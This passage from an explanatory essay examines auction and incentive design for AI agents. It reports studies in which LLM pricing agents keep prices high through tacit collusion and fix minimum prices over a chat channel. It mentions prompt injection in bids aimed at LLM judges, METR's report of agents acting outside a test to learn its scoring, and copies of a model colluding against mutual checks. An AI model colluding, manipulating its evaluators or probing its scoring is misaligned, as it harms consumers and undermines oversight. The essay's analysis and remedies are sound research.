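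The trick is also risky for a bidder who doesn't know the other bids. If somebody else offered 20 for the pair, D's two names would still win, but D would pay 8 under each name for slots worth 11 in total. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) proves that VCG still achieves the greatest total value if all bidders follow a type of cautious strategy that rules out such overbidding. An agent that can predict its rivals' bids has less reason to be cautious.

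*False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) considers a stronger attack, in which a bidder withdraws the bids made under some of its names after seeing the result. Suppose D now wants only one slot, worth 5 to it, while C offers 12 for the pair and E offers 3 for one slot. If D1 and D2 each offer 12, they win and pay 3 each. D would lose money by paying 6 for one useful slot, but if D2 can withdraw without paying, D gets its slot for 3.

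Sellers can use false names too. Suppose a company needs software that one provider can build at a cost of 4 and another at a cost of 10. A VCG purchase pays the cheaper provider 10. If that provider poses as two specialists who each do half the job at a cost of 2, each receives 10 − 2 = 8, and the company pays 16. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) deals with purchases in which sellers can do this. Such purchases could become common with AI agents, since one provider can easily split a job among several agents and the buyer may not know who owns them.

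Identity checks are the most direct defence. Tomašev and colleagues suggest proof of personhood, which would limit each person to one account. But a market for agents also has to record who owns each agent, because one owner can run thousands of copies.

An entry fee would deter D from using two names only if it were at least 5.50 per name, because D gains 11 from them. A and B each gained 5 from honest bidding in the original example, so a fee that high would keep both of them away.

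The institute can also change the auction by selling the pair as a single lot at the second-highest bid. An extra name can then only raise the price. But in the original example, both slots would go to C instead of A and B, and the total value would fall from 17 to 12. Other false-name-proof rules similarly ensure that a bundle never costs one bidder more than its parts would cost several bidders.

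Voting rules are just as vulnerable to extra accounts. In the earlier example, five raters wanted caution levels of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9, and the median was 5. The rater who wants 9 can't move the median by exaggerating, but can raise it to 9 by opening four extra accounts.

### Agreements between bidders

A strategy-proof rule ensures that nobody gains by lying on their own, but participants can still gain by colluding. In the second-price auction with values of 10, 8 and 5, if the team with value 8 agrees to stay out, the winner pays 5 instead of 8, and the two can share the saving of 3.

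The auction's rules also make the agreement easier to keep. The team that stays out can't gain by breaking its promise, because it would have to bid more than 10 to win and would then pay 10. If winners paid their own bids, the team with value 10 would have to bid just above 5 to get the saving, and its partner could bid 6, win and gain 2.

VCG is even more vulnerable. When A and B bid honestly, they pay 7 in total for their slots. If both claim a value of 12, they pay nothing, for the same reason that D1 and D2 did. Identity checks don't help here, because A and B really are different people.

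Some rules leave groups less to gain from colluding. If the institute sold slots at a fixed price of 6, no agreement about bids could lower the price, though the institute would have to know what price to set. In a debate, or under Hudson's joint scoring, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the two have no extra reward to share. This protection fails if both want something outside the game, such as approval for the same faulty software.

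### Pricing software that keeps prices high

Sellers can also collude without any agreement. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a month at a high price and 6 at the competitive price, where neither could earn more that month by changing only its own price. A seller that undercuts the high price earns 15 that month, but its rival then charges the competitive price from then on. The seller gains 5 now and loses 4 in every later month. If sellers value each month's earnings at a fraction δ of the previous month's, the loss outweighs the gain when 4δ/(1 − δ) > 5, or δ is above about 0.56. Patient sellers can therefore keep prices high because they fear a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion, and competition law mostly targets explicit agreements.

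Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that fairly simple programs can learn this behaviour by trial and error. They simulated two competing sellers, each run by a Q-learning program. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' last prices, so it kept a table of 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates, one for the long-run profit from each price after each pair of last prices. After every sale, it adjusted one estimate towards the profit it had just made plus the most it expected to make from then on. It chose many prices at random at first and fewer over time.

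Once the programs had settled, they earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn compared with competition. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to future profits. This suggests that the threat of punishment kept prices high, and not just poor learning, which can have the same effect.

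With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. That would take 97 years if they set one price an hour, although prices began to rise much earlier. Critics also argued that competitors could easily exploit such programs during training.

Language models can keep prices high without that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents run competing sellers for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for its next turn. Two versions of the instructions were tested. Both told the agents to pursue long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the rival was a program, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Profits came close to those of a monopoly when the instructions warned against undermining profit. Prices were lower when the instructions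 mentioned the extra sales from undercutting a rival.

Fish and her co-authors tested whether the prospect of a price war influenced the agents' pricing by resetting the simulation to earlier rounds and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set prices higher by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, so such notes can affect prices. But the effect is modest, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. A later version of the study found similar pricing with GPT-5.2.

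*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found more mixed results. Under the instructions that had produced the highest prices, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% went above the monopoly price. Under the other instructions, the average price was below the competitive price.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the sellers differ. Most of their agents used DeepSeek-R1, and each agent's instructions determined how far ahead it looked.

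| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with more market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results for patience and data match the theory. A short-sighted seller has more reason to undercut, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably punish a cut. A difference in model size didn't have this effect, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Fish and her co-authors found that high prices persisted when firms used different pricing agents, so it isn't settled which differences are enough to prevent collusion.

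All these markets were simulated, with a handful of sellers and simple demand. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of real markets by Stephanie Assad and others, which found that older pricing software raised margins only where all the local competitors used it. No comparable public data exist for language models, which firms have only recently begun to use for pricing.

Agents can also collude openly if they have a way to talk. In the forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, selling agents were told to maximise profit and given an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer used it to agree on minimum prices. Closing the channel may not be enough, because *Institutional AI* (2026) starts from an earlier experiment in which language-model firms divided a market by specialising in different products, without exchanging messages.

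Garra compared three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level. Adding a seller that behaved randomly lowered prices most, though a regulator using this remedy would need goods to sell.

The damages have to grow with the overcharge. In economist Joseph Harrington's model, which inspired this test, a fixed fine doesn't affect the price a cartel eventually settles on. If the cartel has a 10% chance of being caught and the fine is 100, the expected cost is 10 at any price. With damages of three times the overcharge, the expected cost is 30 cents for every dollar of overcharge, so a very high price becomes less attractive.

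Collusion would also undermine schemes in which AI systems check one another. Two copies of a model might coordinate without sending messages because they reason alike. AISI points out that AI agents may be able to show each other their code or reasoning, which would make their promises easier to believe than people's. It also asks what "independent" has to mean when a safety method relies on independent models. Using models from different developers might help, but the pricing experiments are a reason to test this.

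### Reports that influence the judge

In classical theory, a participant picks a report from a list, and the choice doesn't change the outcome rule. When a language model reads the reports, the text can affect how the model applies the rule. The crudest way to exploit this is prompt injection, such as a bid containing an instruction to ignore all other bids. A report can also win because of its style, since language models used as judges tend to favour text they wrote.

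Agents may investigate how they are scored. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI test had acted outside the test, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

*Beyond Self-Resolution*, by Nicolas Della Penna, proposes a defence called *settlement factorization*. Settlement here means working out what to pay each adviser. Suppose a company wants to move its computer systems and asks several providers for plans and forecasts. It could have one language model read the reports, choose a provider, judge the work and set the payments, but a persuasive report could then influence every step. Della Penna splits the process up:

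1. The company turns each report into a fixed record of claims, forecasts and evidence. It treats any instructions in the text as data.
2. It chooses a provider and a plan, using everybody's records.
3. For each adviser, it obtains a verdict from evidence that the adviser's own report can't alter, such as hidden tests, later audits or other advisers' reports. Payment depends on this verdict.
4. It writes an explanation based on the decision and the evidence. The explanation can't change the payments.

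Security engineers use a similar separation to keep untrusted text from controlling an AI agent. But advice is supposed to influence the decision, so the company can't block the report altogether. It only keeps the report from influencing the verdict on that report.

In practice some influence will leak through, perhaps because the judge has seen a summary the adviser wrote. Let ε be the most by which the probability of any verdict can differ from what it would be under a clean evaluation. Let L be the gap between the highest and lowest payment, and m the least that an honest adviser's expected payment exceeds a dishonest one's under a clean evaluation. An adviser may also gain up to D from the decision itself, for instance by winning the contract. Della Penna proves that honest advice remains best if

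m > D + 2Lε.

The factor of 2 is there because the judge may underrate the honest report and overrate the dishonest one.

Suppose payments range from 0 to 100, honesty is worth at least 12 more than lying, and winning the contract is worth 4. With a leakage of 3%, the right-hand side is 4 + 6 = 10, which is less than 12, so the guarantee holds. With 5% it is 14, and the guarantee fails. The company can restore it by tripling all payments, which raises the reward for honesty to at least 36 and the right-hand side to 4 + 30 = 34. But with a leakage of 6% or more, higher payments can't restore the guarantee, because they increase the possible gain from influencing the judge at least as fast as the reward for honesty.

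Random audits can help in that case. If the company settles a third of cases by a completely clean evaluation, the effective leakage falls from 6% to 4%. That is exactly the limit, so the company needs to audit slightly more than a third. The adviser must not be able to influence which cases are audited.

Keeping the verdict separate matters more as the number of advisers grows. Suppose eleven advisers each have an 80% chance of being right, and the company goes with the majority. If everyone's pay depends only on the shared decision and how it turns out, one adviser's lie changes the decision only when the other ten are split evenly, which happens 2.6% of the time. With payments between 0 and 100, an adviser therefore earns at most about 2.6 more on average by being honest than by lying. If the company instead pays each adviser 100 for agreeing with the majority of the other ten, honesty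 earns about 58 more on average, provided the others are honest.

But one person who controls most of the names in that group also controls the verdict, and advisers who collude can agree on a false answer. *Beyond Self-Resolution* leaves both problems to other mechanisms. It also needs one of the methods described earlier, such as a scoring rule, to give people an incentive to be honest. Even a perfectly separate evaluator may be wrong or unfair.

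Separation also has drawbacks. The company has to pay for tests or audits, and reducing reports to fixed records can remove useful detail. Calling the same model twice, once as "decision-maker" and once as "evaluator", isn't enough to separate the roles if both calls receive the same text or share the same biases.

Experiments can reveal a leak, but they can't prove that leakage is small when there are many possible verdicts. To guarantee that it is small, the company has to build a limit into the evaluator. One way is differential privacy, which adds enough randomness to limit how much any one report can change the probability of each verdict. If a report can change these probabilities by a factor of at most 1.03, leakage is below 3%. The added randomness also makes verdicts less informative, which reduces the reward for honesty.

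### An operator who cheats without being seen

Participants also have to trust whoever runs the mechanism. In the second-price auction with values of 10, 8 and 5, the institute can open the sealed bids and tell the winner that the second-highest was 9.90. The winner can't disprove this, because someone might have bid 9.90.

*Credible Auctions* (Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li, 2020) defines an auction as credible if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in ways that no single bidder would detect. The paper assumes that the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately. A sealed auction in which the winner pays its own bid is credible because inventing other bids can't change what the winner owes, but it isn't strategy-proof.

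An ascending auction can be both credible and strategy-proof if it starts at the right price. Suppose bidders' values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and the item is worth nothing to the seller. If the second-last bidder leaves at 8, the seller could secretly keep raising the price as if a rival were still there. But the remaining bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 8 to 10, so raising the price to 9 would give the seller an even chance of 9 or nothing, an average of 4.50. The seller does better to take 8. If the second-last bidder left at 2, the seller would gain by going on to 5. Starting the auction at 5 removes this incentive and also maximises the seller's average revenue.

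Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction designed to maximise revenue can't be both credible and strategy-proof if it takes only one round of sealed bids. The ascending auction can be both, but it takes several rounds. Software agents can bid repeatedly with little effort, so it may suit them better than it suits people.

Cryptography can also stop the auctioneer from inventing a bid after seeing the others, if bidders publish encrypted bids and reveal them later. The auctioneer could still plant bids of 8.50, 9 and 9.50 under false names and reveal only those below the winner's. Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg therefore proposed in 2020 that bidders pay a deposit and lose it if they don't reveal their bid.

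The token-by-token advertising auction described earlier is especially easy to rig because its payments depend on a random number. In the example with the airline and the resort, the airline pays about 0.15 per word on average. An operator who always picks a number just above 0.5 can charge the airline almost 1 for every word. No advertiser could detect this from a single word, so the number should come from a public source that the operator doesn't control.

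### Who guards the guardians?

Someone has to carry out checks like these and punish an operator who cheats. In his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Leonid Hurwicz pointed out that the rules of a mechanism list only the legal moves, while real participants can also make illegal ones. Enforcers are participants too, so they can take bribes or look away, and any enforcers added to watch them could do the same. Hurwicz thought this chain of enforcers could end with people who would enforce the rules out of conviction. An AI monitor doesn't avoid the problem, because someone chooses its instructions and can switch it off.

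Akbarpour and Li deal with secret departures from the rules, but an operator can also change its rules in public. Anthropic's safety policy used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company didn't have adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

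This wasn't cheating in Akbarpour and Li's sense, since the company announced the change and had written the policy itself. Its stated reason may also be sound, because a rule that made sense when a company had a clear lead can do harm without one. But the models of test-based deployment policies assume that the company follows its published rule. If it can drop a pledge when keeping it becomes burdensome, others will rely on the pledge only as far as they expect keeping it to remain in the company's interest.

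A pledge to pause whenever competitors also pause would answer Anthropic's objection, because no company would have to stop alone. Each company would need to know whether the others had stopped, and they would need inspectors they all trusted.
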